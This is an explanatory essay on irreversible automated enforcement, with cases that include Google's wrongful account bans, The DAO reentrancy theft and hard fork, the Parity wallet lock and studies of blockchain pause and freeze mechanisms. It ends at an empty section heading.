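# Irreversible automated enforcement and human override

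## What makes automated enforcement irreversible

Automated enforcement is software that decides that a rule applies to a case and carries out the consequence. Online platforms use it to close accounts, public agencies use it to claim debts from people, and on blockchains it seizes and sells collateral. People can undo some of these actions in minutes but can never undo others. Whether an action can be undone depends as much on contracts and lost time as on the software.

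In late November 2026, Google's automated security systems disabled the developer Noah Dunnagan's account while he was trying to complete an identity check. His post about it on X reached millions of people, and Google restored the account within a day. The journalist Adamya Sharma reported in *A Google account ban just went viral* (2026) that Google called the suspension "a mistake on our part" and said its protections against hijacking occasionally flag an innocent account.

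Enforcement of this kind has four steps: detect, decide, execute, and make final. Google's systems detected unusual signals around Dunnagan's account, decided that they pointed to hijacking or some other abuse, and executed the penalty by disabling the account. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, confirmed that "automated account security signals" had caused the lockout, according to IANS's *Account disabling was mistake, not linked to Gemini and Antigravity* (2026). The penalty never became final. An account that stays disabled for a year may become eligible for deletion, according to TechSpot's *Google expands SMS verification after developer gets wrongfully banned* (2026), and after deletion there may be no mail or photographs left to restore. Google said it had deleted none of Dunnagan's data, although other users said on X that they had regained their accounts and found files and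 emails missing.

Most chances to correct a mistake come between execution and finality. Google allows about a year between the two, while a blockchain transfer may become final within minutes. In the meantime, a penalty in one system can trigger a penalty in another. On the same weekend another developer, Ed Andersen, wrote that trying to pay for fried chicken with his phone had frozen his Google Payments account. He said the freeze stopped his advertising income, which in turn got his YouTube channel suspended from the programme that pays creators.

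In ordinary law, an authority usually makes an accusation, the accused person answers it, and a court or an official decides before anybody collects the fine. Automated enforcement imposes the penalty first, and any argument comes afterwards. Courts sometimes act before deciding a case, with an injunction or an order freezing assets, but a judge has to grant the order and the other side can ask the judge to lift it. Jünemann and Milkau's *Can Code Be Law* contrasts coded rules with the customs of medieval merchants, which merchant courts enforced after a dispute had arisen. A programmer fixes a coded rule beforehand, and it then runs automatically.

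Enforcement also differs from software that only prevents an act. Dunnagan experienced both. Antigravity, Google's coding tool, blocked him from using its models until he proved his identity, which left him no worse off than before he tried. Disabling his account took away something he already had. The distinction is less clear when a block lasts. A bank that stops one suspicious payment has prevented an act, but stopping every payment for a month is a penalty, even if the bank calls it something else.

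### Two meanings of "code is law"

The idea that software can regulate behaviour as law does is older than blockchains. In *The Laws of Cyberspace*, the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig (1998) listed four constraints on behaviour: law, social norms, the market, and what he called architecture, meaning the world as a person finds it. A law may forbid someone to enter a room, disapproval may discourage her, and a ticket price may put it out of her reach, but a locked door stops her. Online, software is the architecture, and a later law article, *Regulation by software*, credits Lessig with the insight that it can constrain behaviour as effectively as law can.

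Lessig's essay *On liberty in cyberspace* (January 2000) uses the internet's basic protocols as its example. They carry data between networks regardless of its content and without reliably identifying who sent it, which makes both political speech and child pornography hard to control. Engineers can change this by adding new layers, such as an identification system. That system might let visitors prove they are over 18 without revealing anything else, or it might disclose their name, address and profession at every check. Which version engineers build depends on their incentives. Lessig concludes that because "people write the code", people can rewrite it, and that the public should test it against constitutional values as it tests the acts of a legislature.

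The slogan acquired a second meaning among people who build on blockchains. A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers hold in identical copies. They add transactions in batches, called blocks, each of which contains a mathematical fingerprint of the one before. No single operator keeps a master copy, so the computers need a procedure for agreeing on which block to add next. Computers called validators check proposed transactions and settle which block joins the record (on Bitcoin, miners do this). In an open network, the procedure picks one participant, partly by chance, to settle each outcome; Jünemann and Milkau call this participant a "referee". Transaction finality is the point after which the network will no longer reverse a transaction. On Bitcoin, each block added after a payment makes a reversal less likely, but the probability never reaches zero.

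A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that moves assets when its coded conditions are met. In *The Limits of Code Deference*, the lawyer Andrew Hinkes describes how this happens. A user sends an asset to the program's address, which gives the code control of it. A designated supplier, known as an oracle, provides outside information such as a market price. If the information satisfies the condition, the code runs. The developers usually cannot change or pause the code after release, so their errors stay in it.

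In 2016 the promoters of The DAO, an investment fund made of smart contracts, marketed it with the words "code is law". Under its terms, no explanation in ordinary language could add to or change the code. Under this doctrine, the program alone determines what is allowed, whatever its authors or users intended.

Lessig's account of how code affects behaviour does not establish that a program's results should stand. A lock, for example, can keep out the rightful tenant. Lessig himself concluded that because programmers choose the rules, everyone else should have a say in them.

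So defenders of code as law need another premise, and the best candidate is consent. Jünemann and Milkau quote, but reject, the scholar Paech's argument that people who join a blockchain network have explicitly or implicitly accepted that its internal rules may produce results that private law would not. But people can hardly consent to what they had no way of seeing. Hinkes points out that nobody had to read The DAO's code to take part, and that users dealt with the fund through interfaces that hid the code. Programmers also cannot foresee every situation a long-running contract will face, so it will produce some outputs that nobody chose.

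Consent binds people because contract law makes it binding. Hinkes concludes that any duty to defer to code "must be grounded in law", and the practice of later ventures supports this. MetaCartel Ventures, an investment group that runs on smart contracts, is incorporated in Delaware like any other company. Its members promise not to sue over what the contracts do, as far as the law allows, and they send "exceptional" outcomes to an internal dispute procedure. They wouldn't need that promise if the program's output were binding by itself. Hinkes thinks such promises may keep all but a narrow set of disputes out of court, so ordinary law can bring code as law close to being true in practice.

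### Technical, legal and practical irreversibility

An action is technically irreversible when the system contains no function that returns the asset. MakerDAO is a lending system on the Ethereum blockchain. Borrowers deposit ether, Ethereum's currency, as collateral, and smart contracts sell the collateral if its value falls too far. In March 2020 the price of ether dropped sharply while the network was congested, and the system's price data failed. According to an account that Hinkes cites, the contracts sold $8.32 million of collateral for 0 DAI, the system's own currency. Under the code, a buyer who pays nothing holds the collateral as securely as one who pays full price, and the contract can't take it back unless the programmers wrote in a way to do so before launch.

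An automated action is legally irreversible when the affected person has no right to have the case reopened, even if an employee could easily undo the action. Redbubble, an online marketplace for artists' designs, admits on its help page *Can my suspended account be reinstated* that its filters occasionally catch the wrong account. It accepts appeals for 60 days after a suspension, but does not promise to answer all of them and accepts no obligation to explain its decisions. After 60 days, the company may still be able to restore the account, but under its rules the user can no longer require a review. Redbubble's deadline governs only its own procedure, while the promise that MetaCartel's members make goes further because it concerns the courts.

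Restoring an account does not recover the sales its owner missed, and in the extreme case the business has closed by the time the account is returned. Ching Tan, a wedding florist in Michigan, lost her Instagram and Facebook accounts in June 2025 when Meta wrongly accused her of child sexual exploitation. She had them back by October, but by then the mistake had devastated a business she had spent more than 17 years building, according to ClickOnDetroit's *Woman's business accounts restored after Meta mistakenly marked content* (2025). A suspension can do this much damage when a business depends on social media. WLRN's *Username not found* (2025) reported that a Miami realtor whom Instagram suspended for about three months that same summer credited social media with some 80% of her income.

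Freezing money raises the same problem. A freeze blocks the movement of assets without yet deciding who is entitled to them, but a long one can do much of the damage of a confiscation, whether software or a bank employee makes the decision. *Frozen or stolen* (Place, 2026) reports the case of Kyle Horn, who owns a precious-metals business in San Diego. Horn says Bank of America almost ruined the business by closing his account with about $50,000 inside. Eighteen months later, he was still suing to get the money out.

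Reversal, which restores the earlier state, must therefore be distinguished from compensation, which pays for harm that reversal cannot undo. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between financial firms and their customers, describes a case involving both in *Business complains bank closes wrong account*. A company asked its bank to close a dormant account, but the bank closed the active one, which cancelled nearly 40 direct debits. The bank reversed the closure by reopening the account, but made further errors in the process. The company still had to work to keep its customers and repair its online reputation. The bank offered £500 in compensation for this, which the company thought was too little.

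Compensation also requires someone who can pay. Hinkes observes that a court cannot compel code to do anything, so its orders have to work through people. He expects that claims against individual participants after the event may often be the best remedy available. If the claimant cannot identify those people, the loss goes uncompensated.

### False positives and false negatives

A false positive is a case that the system penalises although nobody broke a rule, and a false negative is a breach that it misses. Tuning a given detector to produce fewer of one generally produces more of the other.

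Google described its false positives as rare. Even if that is true, many of the people it locks out may be innocent. Suppose hijackers control 1,000 of a platform's million accounts, and its detector catches 99% of the hijacked accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. The platform will disable 990 hijacked accounts and 999 legitimate ones, so about half of the accounts it disables are disabled by mistake.

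How much those 999 errors matter depends on how easily they can be undone. An oversensitive detector is a nuisance if a text message restores the account in five minutes, but a permanent penalty makes every error permanent. Waiting can also be unsafe, because a hijacker whom the system misses can read years of someone's mail, and a thief's blockchain transfer is as final as an honest one. A short freeze is attractive mainly because it can stop the thief and still leave the owner something to recover.

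### In the loop and on the loop

Companies and lawmakers often respond to the risk of false positives by promising a "human in the loop", a phrase that people use for two different arrangements. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish them by what happens if the person does nothing. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce its decision without her. She is on the loop if the system acts by default and she can prevent, change or override the result. An older scale of automation lists the two as neighbouring levels. At level five the computer acts if a human approves, and at level six it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. Baum and Laux regard this as a change in kind. If the reviewer is asleep, the penalty goes ahead at level six but not at level five.

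A mandatory sign-off still counts as a human checkpoint even if the reviewer routinely approves everything. Baum and Laux therefore treat the reviewer's position as necessary but not sufficient, because she also needs the information, ability and authority to use it.

A person on the loop can stop a particular action only if she can step in before it takes effect, as she can when watching live. If she reads about it in last week's logs, she can only adjust how the system handles future cases. The window for stepping in can last hours or days. For example, if a platform holds a batch of bans until a reviewer has had the chance to look through them on Friday, she can still stop any of them. When a system acts too fast for anyone to watch, as a car's emergency braking does, people can still set its limits beforehand and revise them with experience.

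A reviewer who is too late to stop one step of enforcement may still be able to stop a later one. An employee who reads an appeal the day after Google suspends an account cannot prevent the suspension, but she can prevent the deletion, which is a year away. On a blockchain, a transfer may become final within minutes of being executed. Unless the programmers have built in a delay, a reviewer can stop a mistaken transfer only by refusing to approve it beforehand or by catching it in those few minutes.

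## How smart contracts lose or lock money permanently

On 17 June 2016 an attacker took about 3.6 million ether from The DAO, an investment fund whose promoters had advertised that code is law. The security company WithSecure (2016) valued the loss at about $53 million, a third of the fund's money, and reported that the theft took a few hours. The attacker used a function that any investor could call, and the program paid out several times for the same tokens, so the theft required no password or stolen key.

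The DAO had raised more than $150 million, 14% of all the ether in existence, from 11,000 investors, according to Gerard's *The DAO*, a chapter from a book critical of blockchains. Investors received tokens and used them to vote on which projects to fund. To leave, an investor had to "split" by creating a new fund with the same code, known as a child DAO, and moving her share of the ether into it.

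### Paying before updating the balance

The function that carried out a split ran its steps in the wrong order. *Analysis of the DAO exploit* (Daian, 2016) shows that it first moved the investor's ether to the child DAO, then sent her any reward she was owed, and only then set her token balance to zero.

An Ethereum address can belong to a program, which can run when it receives ether. The attacker collected the reward payment at such an address, and the program there called the split function again. The first call had not yet reduced the recorded balance, so the second call paid out in full. Programmers call this flaw reentrancy.

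Suppose the fund holds 1,000 ether and the attacker's tokens are worth 100. Three nested calls then produce this ledger, leaving out the tiny rewards:

| Step | Attacker's recorded balance | Ether in The DAO | Ether in the child DAO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Call 1 pays, then triggers call 2 | 100 | 900 | 100 |
| Call 2 pays, then triggers call 3 | 100 | 800 | 200 |
| Call 3 pays | 100 | 700 | 300 |
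| All three calls finish and update the balance | 0 | 700 | 300 |

The attacker was entitled to 100 ether and got 300. If the function had set the balance to zero before paying, call 2 would have read zero and transferred nothing. In *Ten years after Ethereum's DAO disaster, it's time to try again* (Sirer, 2026), the computer scientist Emin Gün Sirer compares the function to a cash machine that hands over the notes before deducting them from the account.

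Ethereum limits how deeply calls can nest, which would have capped the theft at roughly 30 times the attacker's stake. The attacker avoided the cap by moving the tokens to a second account before the last lines of the function ran. The function then set the first account's balance to zero, but it was already empty, and the attacker moved the tokens back and repeated the attack.

Hacking Distributed's *Thoughts on The DAO Hack* (2016), a blog post from the day of the hack, pointed out that an earlier audit of Ethereum had identified reentrancy as a danger. Three weeks before the hack, Sirer and two colleagues had publicly called for a moratorium on the fund. On 12 June, one of the fund's creators, Stephan Tual, nevertheless announced that no money was at risk.

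The developers had prepared a repair to the function that paid the rewards, but it would not have stopped the attack. The repair would have reduced the second reward to zero, but a payment of zero still runs the recipient's program, and the split function would still have used the old balance. The reward function looked safe when read alone, so a reviewer who checked one function at a time could easily have approved it.

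### How the waiting period held the money

The investors could not stop the theft from inside the fund. Gerard notes that changing its code required two weeks' consensus among them, and the attacker needed only hours. But the attacker couldn't spend the stolen ether yet, because it sat in a child DAO that ran the same code as its parent, and that code blocked withdrawals from every new fund during a creation period.

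On the day of the attack, Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin wrote in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re: DAO Vulnerability* (2016) that the attacker would be unable to withdraw anything for about 27 days, or until about 14 July. Futurism's *The Ethereum Hard Fork is Done* gives the deadline as 21 July. The extra week probably comes from the code's requirement of at least seven days of debate on any proposal to split, because the attacker would have had to split the child DAO in turn to get the ether out. The rescue took effect on 20 July, 33 days after the theft.

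The creation period was meant to give a new fund time to gather investors, and it delayed the thief only by accident. Before the attack, Sirer had objected to the slow exit because it also kept honest investors from getting their money out quickly. The delay was useful in July only because people outside the contract could override the contract before the attacker was paid, which would otherwise have happened a month later.

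Buterin described the first plan, an update that would freeze the money by making the network reject any transaction that reduced the balance of The DAO or its children. This would leave time to discuss refunds. Gerard recounts that by 28 June researchers had found a flaw in the plan. An attacker could send the network long, demanding computations that touched the frozen money only at the end. Computers would have to run each one until it reached the step that triggered the rejection, and enough of these computations could jam the network.

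Meanwhile, a group of friendly hackers calling themselves Robin Hood was draining what remained in The DAO before anyone else could. Morris (2016), in *The Bizarre Fallout of Ethereum's Epic Fail*, described this as an effort to "steal the money back". It succeeded only in part, and the money they rescued ended up in child DAOs too.

### The hard fork of 20 July 2016

A hard fork is a software change that makes new and old versions disagree about which blocks are valid. Computers that refuse the change carry on with a separate blockchain. Most hard forks alter the rules for processing transactions, but this one left them alone, according to Detrio (2017), in *EIP-779*, the technical record of the change. (An EIP is an Ethereum Improvement Proposal, the standard document for suggesting or recording changes to the network.)

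The new software listed the accounts of The DAO, its child DAOs and their reserves. At block 1,920,000, each computer running it moved all the ether in those accounts to a new contract. Investors could then exchange every 100 tokens for one ether, as *To fork or not to fork* (Wilcke, 2016) had set out five days earlier. The fund's curator would distribute the leftover sums.

The fork moved about 12 million ether without erasing any transactions. The theft is still on the record, followed by what Detrio called an "irregular state change", in which the software moved the balances without any transaction from the accounts that held them. According to Buterin's *Hard Fork Completed* (2016), the ether came from both the attacker's contract and the friendly hackers' contract. The attacker had held less than a third of it. Morris's description of the fork as a full rollback that took the ether from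 the hackers' accounts is therefore misleading on both points.

Supporters measured opinion with Carbonvote, a website that weighted each vote by the ether the voter held. More than 85% of the votes favoured the fork, according to *A Pattern Language for Blockchain Governance* (2022). Buterin later acknowledged in *Notes on Blockchain Governance* (2017) that turnout was 4.5%. If that is a share of all ether, as the weighting suggests, holders of less than 4% of the currency voted yes. Carbonvote also ignored votes from known exchange addresses, so people who kept their ether at an exchange had no direct say.

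Buterin concludes that such low turnout makes it hard for the result to look legitimate and that someone with a small share of the coins could swing it. Turnout like this is common on blockchains, though. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (2026), which compares organisations that govern themselves through smart contracts, found that votes on recent proposals typically drew about 4.3% of the token supply. Low turnout is easier to excuse for routine business than for a vote on moving 12 million ether without its holders' signatures.

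The vote only set the fork as the default in Geth, one of the programs that people use to take part in the network. Everyone still had to choose which software to run, and about 85% of miners were mining on the new chain when Buterin announced the fork's success. That is better evidence of support than the vote, but the default also helped the fork, because anyone who updated Geth and changed nothing joined it, while opponents had to start the program with a special setting. Six days later the Ethereum Foundation, which funds the network's development, committed its resources to the forked chain, and Buterin (2016), in *Onward from the Hard Fork*, cited both the vote and adoption by other software projects.

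### Why Ethereum Classic kept the old history

According to the blockchain explorer's page for *Ethereum Block 1,920,000*, some miners refused the fork because Ethereum itself had worked correctly and the defect was in one program that ran on it. They continued the old chain as Ethereum Classic. Its supporters wrote in *The Ethereum Classic Declaration of Independence* that they wanted a blockchain free from "censorship, fraud or third party interference".

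The attacker therefore lost the ether on one chain and kept it on the other. Morris reported that in early September 2016 the thief could begin selling and still controlled about 5% of Ethereum Classic's coins, then worth around $7 million. The split also put other users at risk, because a transaction signed for one chain could be copied onto the other and take effect there.

Most people have since chosen the chain with the refund. Sirer puts Ethereum Classic's market value in 2026 at far less than 1% of Ethereum's. The difference doesn't show who was right about the principle, because most developers stayed with Ethereum and users had good reason to follow them, whatever they thought of the fork.

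### The Parity wallets

In November 2017, a mistake in another program made about 514,000 ether inaccessible to everyone. Parity Technologies supplied a multisignature wallet, a smart contract that holds ether and pays it out only when several owners sign. To save on fees, each wallet contained little code of its own and relied on a single shared library, another contract at a fixed address, for the instructions that moved money.

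Parity's developers had left the wallet library without an owner. A user called its setup function, became its owner, and then called a function that deleted it. The user said this was an accident. Nearly 600 wallets relied on the library's code to pay out money, so their owners could no longer withdraw anything, even though they still had their keys and the blockchain still listed their balances correctly. They could not switch to a new library because the old one's address was written into the wallets' code.

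Deleting the library did not transfer any ether to the user, and neither the user nor the owners could spend it. Nobody had stolen the money or disputed who owned it, but no court order could have helped, because nobody could return it.

EIP-999, proposed in April 2018, would have repaired the damage through a hard fork that placed a corrected copy of the library at the old address. The wallets would have worked again, and each owner could have withdrawn funds with the usual signatures. The proposal was milder than The DAO fork in one respect, because it would not have moved anyone's balance, but it would have required the network to restore code that had been deleted under the network's own rules.

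In a vote weighted by ether, about 55% opposed EIP-999 and 39% supported it. Opponents did not want to edit the blockchain to correct one company's mistake, and many feared a second split like the one that had produced Ethereum Classic. Ethereum's developers never included the proposal in an upgrade, and the ether is still locked.

### Theft, lock and termination

*A Failure Mode Taxonomy and Severity Model for Ethereum Smart Contracts* (Vidal, Ivaki and Laranjeiro, 2026) classifies failures by what an observer sees go wrong, whereas researchers usually classify them by the flaw in the code. It lists 23 kinds of failure, three of which are relevant here.

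They define "duplicated fund disbursement" as several withdrawals from a single valid authorisation, and link it historically to reentrancy. The DAO attack fits this definition, although they do not classify it. In a "permanent asset lock", the balance is recorded correctly but no function can release it. "Involuntary contract termination" means that someone without proper authority destroys or disables a contract.

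In the Parity case, the user terminated the library, and this locked the wallets. Vidal and colleagues classify the event as a permanent lock because they label each case by its main visible effect. Termination and locking can also occur separately. Destroying a contract that holds no money and supports no other contract locks nothing, and a programmer who forgets to write a withdrawal function can lock money in a contract that otherwise works. Ethereum has since restricted how contracts can be destroyed, but Vidal and colleagues warn that developers can still build in their own shutdown functions.

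The taxonomy classifies what the contract did, such as paying several times on one authorisation, and has no category called theft. It does not cover whether the recipient was entitled to the money. Someone who believes that code is law could therefore agree with an angry investor on how to classify The DAO and still disagree about who should have the ether.

The severity scale is harder to accept. Vidal and colleagues place duplicated payment in their highest class, "critical", and permanent lock in their lowest, "minimal", because a lock leaves the ledger correct. They concede that ranking by financial harm would put locks higher, and that the Parity freeze tied up far more value than the January 2026 Truebit incident, which they rate as critical. In that incident, an arithmetic error at the Truebit project let someone create tokens for almost nothing.

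They also argue that releasing a new version of the contract or making a collective decision can fix failures in the lowest class. A new version would not have helped Parity's customers, because their wallets could not use it, and the collective decision went against them. Having funds locked can be worse for an owner than having them stolen, since a thief may be caught or negotiate.

Locks may also be more common than public records show. Vidal and colleagues classified 42 failures on Ethereum reported since December 2025. Five were duplicated payments, and none was a permanent lock or a termination. They attribute the absence of locks and terminations to public trackers, which mostly list profitable attacks. Owners who lock up their own savings by mistake also have little reason to report it.

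### The case for letting losses stand

The argument for never reversing a loss starts with predictability. A merchant who accepts ether wants to know that the payment will stand even if the buyer later regrets it or persuades others that it was unfair. If the network sometimes corrects bad outcomes, the merchant has to guess which ones. Gerard reports a harsher argument from 2016, that incompetent contracts had to be allowed to fail for the health of the whole system. The DAO's investors had plenty of warnings, and investors who expect a rescue have less reason to read them.

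Another question is whom to rescue. A critic quoted by DAO Wiki asked, "Is this something we're going to do every time a smart contract fails?" and wondered whether The DAO was getting special treatment because so many Ethereum insiders had invested in it. The suspicion had some basis, because several leading figures at the Ethereum Foundation were, according to Gerard, curators of the fund, heavy investors in it, or both.

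In a later GitHub request, *Modify Contract Code*, a claimant wanted to recover 4 ether. A commenter opposed changing the blockchain for that, but thought such an extreme case might help to decide where to draw the line. A draft Ethereum Improvement Proposal was meant to standardise these requests by having claimants show that no directly affected party was likely to object. In its example, 328 users had sent 501 ether to an incorrect address that a company published for a token sale. A standard form makes claims easier to compare, but someone still has to decide whether to approve them.

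People who can reverse transactions may be sued, bribed or threatened, and a government can order them to do it. *The Ethereum DAO Bailout Needs A Coin Vote*, an essay written during the dispute, described heavy pressure on the community to support the fork, including what looked like veiled threats against opponents. Such pressure is pointless when nobody can reverse a payment. Ethereum's developers and miners gave up that protection in July 2016, when they showed that together they could reverse one. Since then, they have been able to refuse requests for a reversal, but not on the grounds that it is impossible.

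One reply to "code is law" is that users agreed to a contract's purpose, which does not include its bugs. People put ether into The DAO to finance projects they would choose by vote. None of them would have knowingly joined a fund that let one member take a third of the money. Manzano Kharman and Smyth (2024) state that if code is law, exploiting the software breaks no law, yet the victims lost their funds unfairly. The fund's terms did give the code precedence, but investors could join without reading it. Predictability is also a reason not to enforce the bug, because the investors could not predict it.

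Appealing to a contract's purpose to justify a reversal works best when the purpose is obvious and the reversal harms nobody who acted in good faith. The DAO met both conditions, partly by luck. Everyone knew roughly what share each investor owned, and the waiting period had kept the stolen ether from reaching merchants or exchanges. If the attacker had sold it within the hour, a refund would have meant taking money from the buyers or creating new ether at everyone's expense. When two parties to a trade disagree about their contract's purpose, somebody still has to judge the dispute.

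### Why one loss was reversed and the other was not

Parity's customers had at least as strong a claim under the purpose test as The DAO's investors. Parity's customers had chosen a wallet to store money and had taken no investment risk, and no one else claimed the ether. The network would have restored the library if fairness to the victims had decided the matter.

The size of the losses explains more of why Ethereum reversed the DAO theft but not the Parity freeze. According to Sirer, the DAO attacker controlled about 5% of all ether and another 10% was at risk, which he thought was enough to destabilise the whole system. The Parity wallets held about 0.5%. People who had never bought a DAO token had reason to fear a thief with 5% of their currency. The Parity freeze cost them nothing, and may have made their own ether slightly more valuable by taking some out of circulation.

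The DAO also had a deadline. If nobody acted by 21 July, the attacker would probably get paid. The locked wallets had no deadline and would be just as locked in a year, so opponents of EIP-999 could win by waiting.

Gerard's explanation is that code is law "until the whales", the largest holders, "are in danger of losing money". Insiders' stakes may well have helped The DAO's cause, but Parity had insiders too. Its co-founder Gavin Wood had also co-founded Ethereum, and more than half of the locked ether belonged to a project he led. Their influence did not secure a rescue in 2018, and it may have hurt Parity's case, since a rescue would have benefited the company whose code had failed.

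In 2016, supporters of a fork could play down the risk that it would permanently split the network, but by 2018 the split had happened and Ethereum Classic was trading every day. In both losses, no function in the contract could return the money, but a change to the network's software could. The Parity ether could still be recovered this way, but the loss is irreversible in practice because too few people with the power to change the software have wanted to do so.

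## How blockchains pause, freeze and reverse transactions

When a thief drained The DAO in 2016, Ethereum had no agreed procedure for intervening and had to improvise one in a month. Many blockchain projects now build in an override, a power to stop, change or undo what the software does, and decide in advance who may use it. The exchange Bybit scanned 166 blockchains and reported that 16 could already freeze funds and another 19 could gain the ability with fairly small changes. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) cites that count and compares how overrides performed in attacks over the past decade.

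### Scope and authority

Elem and Talmon classify an override by its scope, meaning how much it affects, and by its authority, meaning who can trigger it. They distinguish five scopes. An attack on the exchange Balancer in November 2025 hit nine blockchains and prompted responses at four of the five:

| Scope | What the override affects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Every application on a blockchain | Berachain's validators halted the chain after the Balancer attack |
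| Asset | One token, whoever holds it | A board at Gnosis Chain stopped major tokens from leaving for other blockchains |
| Protocol | One application | Balancer paused its newer pools |
| Module | One part of an application | Administrators of the lending system Aave can pause the market in a single token |
| Account | Particular addresses | Sonic froze addresses it suspected the attacker of using |

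A pause usually works through a switch in the contract. Each function checks the switch before it runs, and only certain addresses can flip it. Freezing an account across a whole network requires the validators to refuse to process transactions from addresses on a blocklist.

A narrow freeze spares uninvolved users, but an attacker may get around it. Sonic's operators froze the suspected addresses within two hours, but the attacker still got away with 78.5% of the money. The freeze blocked transfers sent from those addresses, so the attacker signed a permission that let another address move the tokens.

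Elem and Talmon classify Sonic's freeze under their most concentrated form of authority, a fixed set of key holders. The set can be as small as one key holder. The lending system Liqwid gave its core team a kill switch that can halt its markets within 5 to 15 minutes with a single signature.

A delegated body is a committee with a limited mandate. StakeWise, which issues tokens representing ether its users have staked, had a seven-member emergency committee on which its developers held only one seat. After the Balancer attacker stole some of these tokens, the committee destroyed them in the attacker's wallet and issued replacements to an address that StakeWise's members control, recovering $20.7 million.

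The slowest way to authorize an intervention is by a general vote or some other decision of the whole community. In March 2023, after the digital dollar USDC fell below its intended price of $1, MakerDAO's members voted to place emergency limits on the part of its system that exchanged USDC for MakerDAO's own currency.

Cases don't always fit one category. Validators halted BNB Chain in 2022, and Sui's validators froze a thief's accounts in 2025, but Elem and Talmon classify the halt under key holders and the freeze under delegated bodies. They also moved two cases out of the voting category when they revised the paper. These choices matter more in a small sample, and only 14 of the cases they studied closely involve a committee or a vote.

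### What the incident data can support

Elem and Talmon collected 705 incidents from 2016 to 2026. They excluded ten collapses, such as that of the exchange FTX, and 94 other cases, such as phishing, because no pause could have prevented those losses. An override could in principle have helped in the remaining 601 incidents, which cost $9.6 billion. People used an override in only 130 of them, about a fifth, but those incidents account for $7.5 billion of the total.

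For 52 interventions, Elem and Talmon could verify the timing and the outcome:

| Authority | Cases | Typical time to contain | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key holders | 38 | About 30 minutes | 38.0% |
| Delegated body | 9 | 60 to 90 minutes | 54.4% |
| General vote | 5 | Days to weeks | 87.8% |

"Success" here is an average of scores for individual cases, not the share of cases that ended well. The five votes scored 100%, 100%, 100%, 73% and 66%, for an average of 87.8%.

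In most of these five cases, something else had stopped the money from moving before the vote, so the results don't show that voting works best. A waiting period held The DAO's ether until the hard fork, and a freeze held the funds that Gnosis Chain recovered by a fork in December 2025. Sui's score of 73% is almost exactly the share of the stolen money that validators had frozen before anyone voted. Communities vote on recovering money that can still be recovered, so a theft that is over in an hour rarely reaches a vote. Elem and Talmon acknowledge that the sample is small and mixed, and that its success is closer to recovery than to containment.

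The gap between key holders and committees is also weak evidence that committees work better. There are only nine committee cases, so changing one from complete success to complete failure would lower their average by 11 points, most of the 16-point gap. Committees were slower than key holders, so speed can't explain their better results, if those results are real. They may have faced easier incidents. Elem and Talmon call delegation the "sweet spot", which is plausible as a design judgement, but nine cases are too few to support it.

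Elem and Talmon also measure containment times from detection, which leaves out the time before anyone notices the attack, and that can be long. In 2022, the operators of the Ronin bridge, a service for moving tokens between blockchains, took six days to discover a $625 million theft, so a kill switch that works in five minutes would have made little difference.

The evidence better supports a more modest finding, that narrow overrides contained at least as much of the loss as broad ones. Narrow measures, applied to an account or module, saved an average of 43.5% of what was at stake, against 40.4% for broad measures, applied to a protocol or network. The medians were much lower, at 25.8% and 10.0% respectively, because a few near-complete rescues pull up the averages.

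The paper's statistical evidence is weaker on the size of losses. Elem and Talmon say that losses follow a power law, a distribution in which a few enormous events make up most of the total. They tested this with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the data and a fitted curve. They found a gap of 0.150 with p below 0.001 and treat this as confirmation. But in a goodness-of-fit test, a p-value that small ordinarily counts against the curve, because data that followed it would almost never show so wide a gap. Even if losses don't follow a power law, they are highly concentrated, since fewer than 50 incidents caused about 80% of the total.

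### The price of a faster override

To compare designs, Elem and Talmon propose a formula:

**Expected cost = standing cost + the sum, over types of incident, of probability × (containment time × damage rate + disruption)**

Having the power to pause, freeze or reverse transactions makes some people trust a project less, even if nobody uses it. The standing cost is what the project loses as a result. Disruption is the harm that using the power does to everyone else.

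Suppose, with invented figures, that one type of attack does $0.5 million of damage a minute and a pause causes $1 million of disruption. Key holders need 30 minutes to act and have a standing cost of $3 million. A council needs 75 minutes, but users trust it more, so its standing cost is $1 million. Each attack then costs $16 million under the key holders (30 × 0.5 + 1) and $38.5 million under the council (75 × 0.5 + 1).

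| Chance of an attack in the period | Expected cost with key holders | Expected cost with the council |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $3.32m | $1.77m |
| 5% | $3.80m | $2.93m |
| 8.9% | $4.42m | $4.42m |
| 20% | $6.20m | $8.70m |

The council is cheaper until the probability passes about 8.9%. Above that, its slowness costs more than the extra trust is worth.

The formula needs to cap losses at the amount the project holds. Without a cap, a three-day vote in this example would produce damage of $2.16 billion, even if the project held only $20 million. With losses capped at $20 million, an attack costs $21 million under the council, and the threshold rises from 8.9% to 40%. If only $10 million is at risk, it is gone after 20 minutes, before either group can act, and the council is always cheaper. A faster response is worth its extra cost only if it comes before the attacker has taken everything.

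Some attacks finish within a single transaction, before any person or monitoring system can respond, so a newer kind of safeguard checks each transaction before it runs. In one system, the Credible Layer, developers write down states that should never occur, such as a healthy loan becoming open to seizure in one step. The computer that orders the transactions simulates each one and drops any that would produce a forbidden state. Elem and Talmon describe this as having "zero false positives by construction", which is true only in the sense that the system blocks exactly what its rules forbid. A rule that is too broad will also block honest users.

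The standing cost is the hardest figure to estimate. Elem and Talmon calculate an estimate by multiplying a project's market value by a discount for distrust and by one minus the average sentiment towards the override. They measured sentiment in 271 posts with a program that scores words as positive or negative on a scale from −1 to +1. The average was +0.028, which they take as a sign that communities tend to accept interventions.

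A score so close to zero is poor evidence of acceptance. The program measures the emotional tone of the wording, so an angry post about the thief could count against the people who stopped him. One of the cases rests on three posts, and people who post about a hack may differ from those who lost money in it but didn't post. The scores also don't show that sentiment changes the standing cost, because Elem and Talmon built that relationship into the formula. They concede that standing cost and disruption are better treated as "structured thinking tools" than as quantities a designer can measure with confidence.

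### Balancer's expired pause window

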